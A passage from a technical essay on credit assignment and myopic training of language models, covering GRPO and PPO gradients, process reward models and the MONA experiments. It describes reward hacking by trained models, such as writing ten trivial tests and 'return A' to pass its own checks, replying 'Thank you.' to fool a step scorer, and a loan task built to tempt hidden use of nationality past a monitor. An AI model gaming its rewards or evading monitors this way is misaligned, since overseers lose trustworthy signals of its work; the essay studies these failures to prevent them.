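Alternatively, treat each token as an action. The state is the question plus the text so far. Every token earns a reward of zero except the last, which earns $r(o)$. The standard gradient for a problem with many actions multiplies each action's log-probability gradient by the return from that point on:

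$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) \Big]$$

The only reward comes at the end, so with a discount factor of 1, the return $G_t$ equals $r(o)$ at every token. We can therefore move $r(o)$ outside the sum. By the first equation, the remaining sum equals $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$, so the result is the gradient from the one-action description.

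The two gradients are equal for every sampled response, not just on average. The computer does the same multiplication in both cases, so no test on the trained network could reveal which description its developers had in mind. One description has a credit horizon of a single step, and the other has a horizon of thousands of steps with no discounting. In both, credit stops at the end of the response, so the training gives no credit for later responses. Whether the training is short-sighted depends on what counts as a step.

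The agreement holds only if the discount factor is exactly 1 per token, because any lower value shrinks the reward credited to early tokens. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of published methods, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to 1. They point out that a lower value would favor shorter responses and suggest it as a way to control length.

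### What practice has added

The GRPO formula departs from the clean gradient in a few places, and much of the work since 2024 concerns those departures.

GRPO's loss divides each response's term by its length in tokens, $T_i$, a factor that does not appear in the policy-gradient derivation. As a result, each token in a wrong 20,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong 2,000-token answer. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, divides by a constant instead of by each response's length, and drops the division by the group's standard deviation.

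*DeepSeekMath* computes and clips one ratio $\rho$ per token, while *DeepSeek-R1* writes the objective with one ratio for the whole response. Right after sampling, all ratios equal 1 and the two forms give the same gradient, apart from the length factor. The gradients diverge as the model changes, because per-token clipping can remove the update for one token while its neighbours still get theirs. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and made 16 updates from them, so by the last update the model had changed since it generated the responses. GSPO, another 2025 variant, uses a single length-adjusted ratio for the whole response because the reward is also given for the whole response.

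Researchers also disagree about the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) keeps it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplified, applies the penalty as a small negative reward at every token. Without discounting, these negative rewards add up over the response, and DeepSeek argues that PPO may therefore unintentionally discourage long answers. GRPO instead puts the penalty directly into the objective.

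The newest variants in the survey by Yang and colleagues still adjust the same parts. GDPO (2026) normalises each reward separately when a response has several, and DPPO (2026) replaces clipping with a direct limit on how far each token's probabilities can change. Most methods still wait for the final reward and give every token in the response the same credit. The survey covers published papers, so companies may train their largest models differently.

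### Value estimates and the horizon

PPO gives each token its own advantage, but this doesn't make training more short-sighted as long as each token's credit still includes the final reward.

PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to forecast the final reward from the text so far. Call the forecast before token $t$ $V(s_t)$. The simplest way to use it is to replace the reward $r$ with $r - V(s_t)$. A token then gets credit only for how much better the response turned out than the text up to that point had led the forecaster to expect. The subtraction does not change the average update, because the forecast doesn't depend on which token the model picks next:

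$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, V(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = V(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = V(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting the forecasts from the reward reduces noise in the update. Without the subtraction, every token in a correct answer to an easy question gets a large push upward, though the answer would probably have been correct anyway. Poor forecasts remove less noise, but they don't bias the update. The group average in GRPO reduces noise in a similar way, with one estimate per question.

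Most implementations of PPO use the forecasts in a second way too, through a setting called $\lambda$. With no discounting, the advantage is

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^{l}\, \delta_{t+l}$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change in the forecast once token $t$ is in place. At the last token, $\delta$ is the actual reward minus the last forecast. If $\lambda = 1$, all the intermediate forecasts cancel and the formula gives $r - V(s_t)$ again. If $\lambda = 0$, each token's credit is only the immediate change in the forecast, and the actual outcome reaches the early tokens only through what the forecaster has learned. If the forecasts are exact, both settings are right on average. If they are not, a lower $\lambda$ puts more weight on the forecaster's mistakes.

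In a long response, $\lambda$ can have this effect even when it is only slightly below 1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, the actual reward counts for less than 1% of its value a hundred tokens back. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ and nearly as well at $\lambda = 1$. This is consistent with distorted forecasts having in effect shortened the horizon, but the comparison covers one model on one benchmark, and DeepSeek didn't measure the forecasts' errors there.

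VinePPO, a method from 2024, judges a partial response without the learned forecaster, by having the model finish it several times and averaging the rewards. Each token gets its own credit and the horizon still runs to the end of the response, but the completions take extra computing time.

### Two tokens

A two-token response is enough to show the difference between crediting tokens separately and ending the credit early. Suppose a model can write only "a" or "b" in each position and starts by choosing at random. Each of the four possible responses then has probability one quarter, and the average reward is 0.475.

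| Response | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.4 | −0.075 |
| ab | 0.5 | +0.025 |
| ba | 0 | −0.475 |
| bb | 1 | +0.525 |

There is also a per-token scorer, which gives 0.6 to a first token "a" and 0.3 to a first token "b".

If the first token gets credit only for that score, training favours "a". The second token gets credit for the finished response's reward, so the model learns to write "b" after "a" and gets 0.5. It can't do better after starting with "a", because the only response with a higher reward is "bb".

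With response-level credit, a first token "a" receives −0.025 on average (the mean of −0.075 and +0.025) and a first token "b" receives +0.025, so the initial push towards "b" is slight. The push on the second token is much stronger, since after "b" the model gets +0.525 for another "b" and −0.475 for an "a". As the model learns to follow "b" with another "b", the average reward for starting with "b" climbs from 0.5 towards 1, and the first token gets more credit for what it makes possible, even though it is never scored on its own.

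Treating tokens as actions isn't the cause of the failure. With no discounting and the reward at the end, the token-level description gives the same update as the response-level one and also leads to "bb". Nor does the scorer do harm when the training code merely subtracts its ratings as a baseline. The harm comes when its rating replaces the outcome. Under the $\lambda$ formula, the first-token advantage of "a" over "b" for the model that chooses at random is

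$$(1-\lambda)(0.6 - 0.3) + \lambda\,(0.45 - 0.5) = 0.3 - 0.35\,\lambda$$

where 0.45 and 0.5 are the average rewards after each first token. The formula favours "a" whenever $\lambda$ is below about 0.86.

The example makes response-level credit look better than it should in two ways. First, the scorer is fixed and wrong. No response that starts with "a" earns 0.6, and a forecaster that kept learning from the rewards would correct this. Second, the model starts with an even chance of finishing "b" well. If it wrote the second "b" only 30% of the time, starting with "b" would earn 0.3 on average against 0.45 for "a", and response-level training would also favour "a" at first. Training would come to favour "b" only if the model still tried it often enough to learn the better ending. This is harder with long responses, because a model may rarely or never sample the good continuation.

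Response-level credit also doesn't depend on why "bb" is rewarded. If the second "b" fools the checker only when it follows the first, then "bb" is a two-token reward hack, and training reinforces both tokens.

### The steering test

In 2022, Murphy and Megan looked for behavioural evidence that a model's horizon was longer than one token. They defined a myopic language model as one that picks each token to minimise the loss on that token alone. A non-myopic model can accept a worse next token for the sake of the tokens after it. They expected training on whole responses to produce non-myopic models, because the update for each token then depends on what the model wrote afterwards.

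In a simplified version of their prompts, the model was asked to choose at random between option A, a string of profanity and conspiracy theories, and option B, a friendly offer of help. They measured the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B" as the next token. Neither letter is offensive in itself, so they reasoned that if the model preferred "B", it must be looking ahead to the text it would have to write after "A".

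They ran 1,088 such prompts and 1,122 controls in which both options were toxic or both were helpful. They tested four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and the four GPT-3 base models behind them. The base models showed almost no preference. All the InstructGPT models except Curie leaned clearly towards the helpful letter, and all four were close to even on the controls. The prompts came from about 32 pairs of options and 25 templates, so they are much less varied than their number suggests, and Murphy and Megan advise readers to widen the error bars.

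They also concluded that the result didn't show what they had hoped, because a model might treat the letter "A" as bad simply because it stands next to toxic text in the prompt, without anticipating anything. The choice of models was also a problem, since OpenAI had clarified that it had not used reinforcement learning on most of them. It had trained them to imitate human-written demonstrations and model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Imitating the demonstrations is ordinary next-token prediction. Imitating top-rated outputs is closer to response-level credit, because it raises the probability of every token in a response that someone approved as a whole. If the model being trained had written those outputs itself, the update would be the gradient derived above, with a reward of 1 for a top score and 0 otherwise. So the experiment doesn't show which kind of training, if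 either, caused the steering.

Murphy and Megan designed a follow-up to separate the explanations. In half the prompts, a bare letter would be a sensible complete answer. In the other half, the model would be told to *say* one of the two options depending on a coin flip, so choosing "A" would normally commit it to writing out the toxic text. They would count stronger steering on the second half as non-myopia, and equal steering as probable myopia. The post reports no results from this experiment, which was still in progress at publication.

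In the comments, one reader raised a problem that the follow-up would not have solved, using three imagined models. The first only predicts the next token, but its prompt describes a conversation with an AI that never says anything offensive. The second imitates the first without needing the prompt. The third was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of each conversation for staying inoffensive. All three would avoid the letter "A", because toxic text tends to follow it. The reader argued that either all three should count as myopic or none should. Murphy replied that the first model's steering was consistent with myopia, but the third's probably came from non-myopic reasoning, because training had scored it on many tokens at once.

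Murphy's distinction is reasonable if "myopic" describes the training. Next-token prediction gives the letter no credit for the text after it, while the end-of-conversation reward does. But the test is based on outputs, which can be identical under both kinds of training. The model trained on next-token prediction would presumably also steer away from "A" more strongly when the prompt implies that it will repeat the option, because an inoffensive conversation is then even less likely to contain "A". Stronger steering would therefore show that the model anticipates toxic text, which a next-token predictor can also do.

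Other readers questioned the choice of unit. One wanted to reserve "non-myopic" for models that give something up now for a benefit in a later episode. Murphy answered that a limit at the episode boundary would be harder to verify, because an inspector would have to work out how far ahead a model optimises. With a limit of one step, the inspector would only have to detect whether the model optimises over several steps at all. That is an advantage if a step is a large unit. If a step is a token, though, response-level training rewards the very optimisation that the inspection is meant to detect, and a model that defines a useful variable early in a proof would fail along with one that plots against its overseers. Another reader thought that myopia within a sentence had little to do with myopia on the timescales where actions matter, and noted that developers could remove most of the myopia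 within a sentence by having the model search over several continuations before committing to one, which would hardly change how safe the model was.

### Planning in long traces

The amount of text under one reward has grown quickly in DeepSeek's training runs. In 2024, the GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero's final cap was 64 times as long. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its average response grew steadily longer although DeepSeek did not reward length. Accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the cap, which suggests that the old cap had been limiting the model's performance.

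In the longer traces, the model checked its work, tried alternative approaches and reconsidered earlier steps more often. DeepSeek noticed a sudden rise in its use of the word "wait" during reflection. In one example, an intermediate version of the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, remarks on an "aha moment" and starts again from the original equation.

This is good evidence that response-level credit reinforces behaviour that helps much later in the response. An abandoned attempt would get no reward on its own, but under GRPO it gets the same positive advantage as the correct solution that follows it. Revising is different from planning, though. A model can revise just by detecting a mistake in what it has already written, whereas planning requires it to choose an early token because of something it will write later.

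One of DeepSeek's explanations suggests that models do not plan far ahead. DeepSeek argues that forecasting networks struggle with long traces because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at first, which makes a partial response a poor guide to the final reward. If traces mostly carried out a plan fixed at the start, their openings should predict the reward better than that. DeepSeek offers this as a reason for choosing GRPO, not as a measurement, so it is only a hint.

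More direct evidence comes from work by Wang and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues summarise. Wang's group found that reinforcement learning first consolidates a model's low-level procedural skills and then shifts towards high-level strategic planning. They also proposed a training method, HICRA, that concentrates updates on planning tokens instead of spreading them evenly. This suggests that planning language becomes an important target as training proceeds, but it doesn't establish that a sentence stating a strategy controls what the model does thousands of tokens later. The rhyme experiments tested that kind of control by changing a model's hidden state and checking whether the following words changed accordingly. They covered only a single line of verse, whereas a response from R1-Zero could run to 65,536 tokens.

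It is also unclear how much of this behaviour reinforcement learning creates. DeepSeek reports that the pre-training data for R1-Zero's base model contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of its web pages included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. It thinks this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen. A reader of the steering post made a similar point about preference training, arguing that a next-token predictor already computes a lot about what comes later and that the reward mostly changes how the model uses it.

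## Rewards for separate steps of a reasoning trace

When a single reward covers a whole response, a correct line and a false start get the same credit. Process rewards are finer, because they score intermediate parts of the work as well as its result. The scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a network that reads the problem and the trace so far and outputs a number for the latest reasoning step. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of these networks, write the score as

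$$r_i = R_\theta(p,\, \tau_{1:i-1},\, \tau_i)$$

where $p$ is the problem, $\tau_i$ is reasoning step $i$ and $\tau_{1:i-1}$ stands for the steps before it. No later step appears in the formula, so training on these scores can look myopic. But the formula only defines the reward. If the training code adds the scores up, an early step still gets credit for the high scores it makes possible later.

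### The first step-level scorers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared rewards for final answers with rewards for reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each line of a solution counted as one step. Annotators marked the first line that contained a major mistake. Every line before it was labelled correct, and that line and all later ones were labelled incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 model-written solutions. They trained a process reward model (PRM) on these labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

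They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the scores, treating each line as a separate episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next line, the code kept the one with the highest score, and the model continued from there. It then learned to imitate the finished solutions. No line got credit for the lines after it, so this was myopic training with the reasoning step as the unit.

Among this model's solutions with a correct final answer, 3.8% contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 12.4% for a model that learned from final answers alone. Models of the second kind could write that "there are 2 days in a day" and still get the right number. The figures are noisy. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if a mistake counts only when both raters mark it, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough. Step labels were also less essential than this gap suggests. Uesato and colleagues trained another scorer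 only on whether final answers were right, and a model that learned from its scores had a rate of 5.5% on the same measure. That scorer agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and they warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers.

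In 2023 Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human judgements of single reasoning steps. With a process reward model trained on step labels, they solved 78% of a representative sample of problems from MATH. This reward model significantly outperformed one trained on final answers.

### Where to cut

Reasoning traces are usually cut into steps at line breaks because a program can find them easily, but a model makes most of its decisions elsewhere. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats the 2% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability as decision points. In a set of maths solutions, only 2.7% of the decision points were line breaks, while mathematical expressions made up 3.85% of the tokens and 21% of the decision points. A score at the end of a line therefore covers several decisions and can't show which of them went wrong.

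The method cuts the trace at decision points. Its 2% setting is based on a claim about how much of human thinking is deep thinking, which is weak justification. In program code, 80% of the cuts fell in comments, although comments made up 19% of the tokens, and 91% of those comments planned the lines that followed. Scoring at such a cut evaluates a plan before any of its code is written.

Splitting a trace at a fixed length, say every 50 tokens, works in any subject and needs no rule for finding where a step ends. But a cut can land anywhere, even in the middle of a number. If a step ends at "12 × 15 = 1", the scorer has to rate it without the digits that would make the answer 180 or 170.

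Dividing a trace by meaning gives each step one complete claim or action, so it is clear what is being scored. Experts can do this well but slowly. Liu, Xu and colleagues list two methods, CFPRM and HRM, that approximate it by merging adjacent steps. Meaningful units can be harder to score. In systems that look up documents as they reason, each step mixes an inference with a search, and *PRO-Step* (2026) scores both whether the logic holds and whether the retrieved passages support it.

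Liu, Lu and colleagues tested how much it matters where a reasoning trace is cut into steps. They had four PRMs each pick the best of 64 solutions, once using scores at the usual positions and once using scores at five random positions.

| PRM | Usual positions | Accuracy, usual positions | Accuracy, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, Llama version | Low-confidence tokens | 90.45% | 90.22% |
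| AdaptiveStep, Mistral version | Low-confidence tokens | 85.82% | 86.96% |
| Math-Shepherd | Line breaks | 86.50% | 86.20% |
| ER-PRM | Line breaks | 88.70% | 87.71% |

The largest change is 1.1 points, and it favours the random positions. This test is more forgiving than training because it uses only each solution's lowest step score and needs to find just one good solution among 64. In training, every score changes the probability of the text near it.

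### What a step score predicts

Step labels can record either whether a step is correct or its value, meaning how likely the solution is to succeed from there. Value labels are easy to automate. AdaptiveStep has the model finish the solution eight times from the end of each step, and labels the step 1 if any of the eight answers is right and 0 otherwise. This rule is generous, since a step from which the model succeeds only 10% of the time gets a 1 with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%.

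Other methods score a step by the fraction of completions from it that succeed, which is noisy. With eight completions and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 18 percentage points. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore has the process reward model (PRM) predict a distribution over success rates, so that later code can treat a confident estimate of 0.5 differently from an uncertain one.

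Value labels make a step's reward depend on what may follow, even when the step is credited only with its own reward. Correctness labels can do this too. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if the correct solution could no longer be reached without undoing it, so annotators had to consider where each step led.

### Adding the scores up

Each reasoning step gets credit for its own score. The discount factor, applied here once per step, sets how much credit the step also gets for later scores, from none ($\gamma = 0$) to full credit ($\gamma = 1$).

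In an invented example, a model can begin a problem in two ways. It can define a helpful variable, which looks like a detour and scores 0.5, and then finish in two clean steps that score 0.9 each. Or it can start calculating, which scores 0.7, and then take two confused steps that score 0.3 and 0.4.

| Credit rule | Define a variable: credit for steps 1, 2, 3 | Calculate at once: credit for steps 1, 2, 3 |
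|---|---|---|
| Own score only ($\gamma = 0$) | **0.5**, 0.9, 0.9 | **0.7**, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Own and later scores ($\gamma = 1$) | **2.3**, 1.8, 0.9 | **1.4**, 0.7, 0.4 |

Training favours calculating immediately if each step is rewarded only with its own score, whereas it favours defining the variable first if each step is also rewarded with the scores of later steps, which contribute 1.8 of the 2.3 points for defining the variable. The PRM gives the same scores in both rows.

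The safety case for process rewards depends on the first row. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that could nudge its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They argue that if users rate each action separately, the nudge's effect on later ratings adds nothing to its own reward, so training does not select for nudging. Summing the ratings restores the incentive. The MONA experiments, described next, keep a reward for every step and shorten the horizon.

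### From the sum to the minimum

In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues name summing step scores as a primary cause of reward hacking with PRMs. The finding comes from *Stop Summation*, in which Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 problems from MATH. With summed scores, the 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

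One of their training examples shows why. It has three steps of preliminary thinking and six of solution, and the final answer is wrong. The thinking steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The solution steps scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Summation gives the first thinking step a credit of 2.54 despite the wrong answer. The fourth step scored 0.90 but gets a credit of −0.17 because of the mistakes after it. Training on such traces makes thinking steps more likely and solution steps less likely. The model would have received a higher total reward, 2.71, by stopping after the third step, and it eventually learned to think without solving anything.

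Cheng and colleagues borrowed their remedy from the way developers use PRMs to choose among finished solutions, which is usually to judge each solution by its worst step. If $w$ is the position of the worst step, the credit becomes

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In the example above, the worst step is the seventh, so steps 1 to 7 get −0.70 and the last two get nothing. The training code uses a smooth version. It replaces each score with

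$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and then sums as before. Low scores get the largest weights, and as $T$ approaches zero only the worst step counts.

With the minimum rule, the same model averaged 49.3% across the benchmarks, against 48.3% for a version rewarded only by a check of the final answer. On one benchmark, methods that included PRM scores needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. Using PRM scores throughout and adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, but almost all of that lead comes from AMC23, where the mixed method scored 82.5% and answer checking 60%. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0% and 45.3%. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which inflates the scores of every method.

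The minimum rule delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. In every experiment that used PRM scores alone, accuracy dropped sharply around update 270 while the PRM scores kept rising. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The PRM scores a response from left to right, without access to later text, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Taking the minimum doesn't help when a response has only one harmless step, because that step's score is the minimum. Runs with some answer checks stayed stable.

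Yang and colleagues report the result without repeating the experiment, and the original runs cover only mathematics and fairly small models. Other researchers are cautious about using PRMs in training. DeepSeek had listed them among its unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng and colleagues note. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that PRMs are often better than outcome scorers for choosing among solutions, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better. *VeriGate* (2026) calls naive reliance on PRM scores as the main reward problematic because a model can exploit systematic flaws in the scorer.

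### The horizon under the minimum rule

The minimum rule leaves training as far-sighted as before. In the invented example, an opening that defines the variable gets 0.5, and one that calculates at once gets 0.3, the score of the bad step that follows. The opening's reward still depends on a later step, and it would even if that step came two hundred steps later.

Using the minimum step score instead of the sum reduces the amount of credit available. A sum grows with every extra step that scores above zero, so it rewards padding. A minimum can never exceed the highest single score, and an extra step can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Steps after the worst one get no credit, so a model that makes a bad mistake and then recovers gets nothing for the recovery. This suits reasoning models poorly, because their traces contain many false starts and corrections.

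Setting $\gamma = 0$ would not make the smooth version myopic either. The denominator of each adjusted score $r_i^*$ contains all the other scores, including those of later steps, so $r_i^*$ depends on the future even before the adjusted scores are summed.

Some multi-step reward hacks also remain possible. Suppose the PRM would score a false step in a solution 0.2, but ambiguous notation in the opening raises that score to 0.6. If the opening itself scores 0.6 and the other steps score higher, the minimum step score rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and training reinforces the notation. If the opening were credited only with its own score, it would get 0.6 whether or not it hid the mistake.

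### What finer steps buy and cost

A short step is easier to check than a long one, and a mistake in it is easier to locate. For some tasks, a program can do the checking. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets step labels from Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that scores proofs written in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has code check each step against a declared specification instead of using a learned scorer. This needs no step labels and leaves no scoring network for the model to fool, but it requires a task for which someone can write the specification.

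Dividing a reasoning trace into more steps usually requires more labels. The programming answers in Liu, Lu and colleagues' training set average 14.4 lines, and their method divides them into an average of 5.69 steps. At eight completions per step, that is about 46 completions per answer, compared with 115 if each line were a step. A 20,000-token trace divided every 100 tokens would need 1,600 completions.

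A trace's total score also depends on how it is divided into steps. Suppose three lines, each treated as a step, score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, because the second contains a slip that the third corrects. The sum is 2.2 and the minimum is 0.4. If the last two lines are merged into one step, the PRM may score that step 0.8 because the slip is corrected within it. The sum then falls to 1.7 and the minimum rises to 0.8, although the text hasn't changed.

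The scale of the scores also matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests scoring each step by the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. These scores are never positive, so summing them usually penalizes extra steps. For example, ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each total −1.05, and twenty total −2.11. If every probability were exact and conditional on the earlier steps being right, then by the chain rule the total would be the log-probability that the whole trace is correct, however the trace was divided into steps, but a learned PRM is not guaranteed to be that consistent.

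A model that writes its own step boundaries can exploit step rewards by changing how many steps it writes. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce noise by subtracting the average step score of the other responses from each step's score. If that average is 0.3 and two responses both total 0.6 before the subtraction, a response with two steps ends up at 0 and one with six steps at −1.2. Their model learned to put everything into a single step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to score.

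## Short-sighted training across two turns: the MONA experiments

Even when every step has its own score, the training code can add later scores to earlier ones, so an action can still get credit for what happens after its step. Farquhar and colleagues compared training with and without this longer credit, using the same tasks and rewards in both arms. In the ordinary arm, an action got credit for every later reward in the episode, while in the arm that used Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), credit stopped at the end of the step. For their language models, a step was a complete response.

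### Two sources of foresight

A short horizon gives an agent no reason to do preparatory work. MONA fills the gap with a forecast. Its agent looks for the policy

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \big)$$

The instantaneous reward $r^I$ measures what the action achieves right away, which is often nothing for an intermediate step. The non-myopic approval $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The agent receives both immediately.

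In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish "foresight-via-optimization", which comes from adding up later rewards, from "foresight-via-reward", which comes from the overseer. Suppose an agent writes a research plan and then a report. Ordinary training reinforces the plans that came before high-scoring reports, while MONA reinforces the plans that the overseer expects to help. If a plan raises the report's score in a way the overseer doesn't anticipate, such as by confusing the grader, ordinary training still reinforces it, but MONA gives it no extra reward.

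MONA also gives no extra reward to a plan that is excellent for reasons the overseer can't follow. In the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol, top players at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to teach such a move, and may be unable to.

To forecast an action's consequences, the overseer can hear the agent's explanation, run a prediction market or even commission a research project, but it must not look at what the action actually leads to. This rules out many automatic process rewards, including value labels that depend on whether a model's completions of a partial solution reach the right answer.

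If the forecast were perfect, the short horizon would cost nothing. Let $v_\pi(s)$ be the total reward one can expect from state $s$ onwards if a policy $\pi$ is in charge, and let the overseer use it as the approval. Then

$$r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) = r^I(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\big[v_\pi(s_{t+1})\big] = Q_\pi(s_t, a)$$

where $Q_\pi(s_t, a)$ is the expected total from taking $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. If $\pi$ is the best possible policy, picking the action with the highest $Q_\pi$ is optimal too. If $\pi$ is a merely competent expert, a standard textbook result guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that MONA can improve on imitation.

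Both results measure performance by the reward the designers wrote down, so they concern capability rather than safety. A perfect forecast of a flawed reward would lead the agent to the reward hack. MONA's safety therefore has to come from a difference between what the overseer approves and what the written reward encourages.

### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the safety argument with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. One node is the agent's decision, and others are utility nodes, which represent the quantities that training makes the agent pursue. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could get more utility by controlling that quantity directly. In a diagram with one decision, the incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the quantity, to a utility node.

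In their diagram, $s_t$ is the state that action $a_t$ brings about (in the objective above, it is the state before the action). An arrow runs from $a_t$ to $s_t$, from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and so on to the end of the episode. Each state also has an arrow to its own reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning every one of those rewards is a utility node, so for any later moment $j$ there is a path

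$$a_t \to s_t \to s_{t+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

and the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. In MONA the only utility nodes for $a_t$ are $r_t^I$ and $r_t^A$, and both hang directly from $s_t$. A path that goes on to $s_{t+1}$ never reaches a utility node. The theorem therefore gives the MONA agent a control incentive over $s_t$, $r_t^I$ and $r_t^A$, and over no later state or reward.

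The approval $r_t^A$ is still on that list. A MONA agent can gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. But it can't gain from an action now that makes a later approval easier to get.

The theorem also depends on the diagram having no arrow from $s_{t+1}$ to $r_t^A$. If the overseer waits to see $s_{t+1}$ before approving $a_t$, that arrow exists and completes the path $a_t \to s_t \to s_{t+1} \to r_t^A$. The agent then again has an incentive to influence the later state, even though $\gamma$ is still zero. The method therefore has to forbid the overseer from looking at outcomes.

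### Writing tests, then code

The first experiment models a developer who relies on an AI system for part of that system's evaluation. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a short programming problem and wrote ten test cases for it. It then wrote a program to solve the problem. Each response could be up to 4,096 tokens long.

A frozen copy of the same model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention coverage. The reward for the program was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The reward for the tests was weighted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each arm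 with ten random seeds.

In this invented example, the credit horizon determines which test set gets the higher reward. Suppose the model's program would pass all ten tests of a trivial set but only seven of a thorough one, and the rater scores the thorough set 0.2 higher. After weighting, the rater's preference gives the thorough set a 0.02 advantage. In the ordinary arm, the test response also gets credit for the program's reward, which gives the trivial set a 0.3 advantage and outweighs the rater's preference. In the MONA arm, the 0.02 is the only difference, so the thorough set gets the higher reward.

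The ordinary agent's tests became narrower after 300 to 400 updates, before the training curves showed any clear sign of trouble. After about 500, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, all ten tests used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program was `return A`. The MONA agent wrote `sorted(A)`. The eight extra characters added 0.016 to its length penalty, so the wrong program scored slightly higher. Later, the ordinary agent settled on programs that returned a constant.

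The ordinary agent earned more measured reward, but the MONA agent did better on the held-out tests that the developers trusted. Both agents tried the trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

Filan questioned this result in his interview with David Lindner. Trivial tests are correct, so a rater that checks only correctness should give them full marks, and a MONA agent would have no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that nothing would push the model towards them either, and that it wouldn't start out writing them. Filan doubted this, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write. Lindner then said he thought the main reason was that the rater probably also favored comprehensive tests somewhat, despite its instructions. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

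Lindner considers the imperfect rater a fair model of a human who finds ten identical tests odd without knowing why. That is plausible, but it also means the experiment does not show that myopic training prevents this hack in general. Both arms used the same rater, so the credit horizon clearly caused the difference between them. However, where a MONA agent ends up depends on the overseer's preferences and, if the overseer is indifferent, on the model's behavior before training.

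### Reviewing loans

The loan experiment models a developer who monitors an agent's reasoning for information the agent shouldn't use. In the first response, the same Gemini model summarised a synthetic loan application. In the second, it accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. A monitor read the whole summary and deducted up to 1 point for any discussion of nationality, including indirect hints.

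Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality would be tempting. They labelled an applicant "accept" if income exceeded expenses, flipped 30% of the labels at random, and then assigned nationality to match the final label exactly. Cash flow therefore predicts 70% of the correct decisions, while nationality predicts all of them. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one cost 1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average at most

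$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

and an agent that knew the nationality could average 1.

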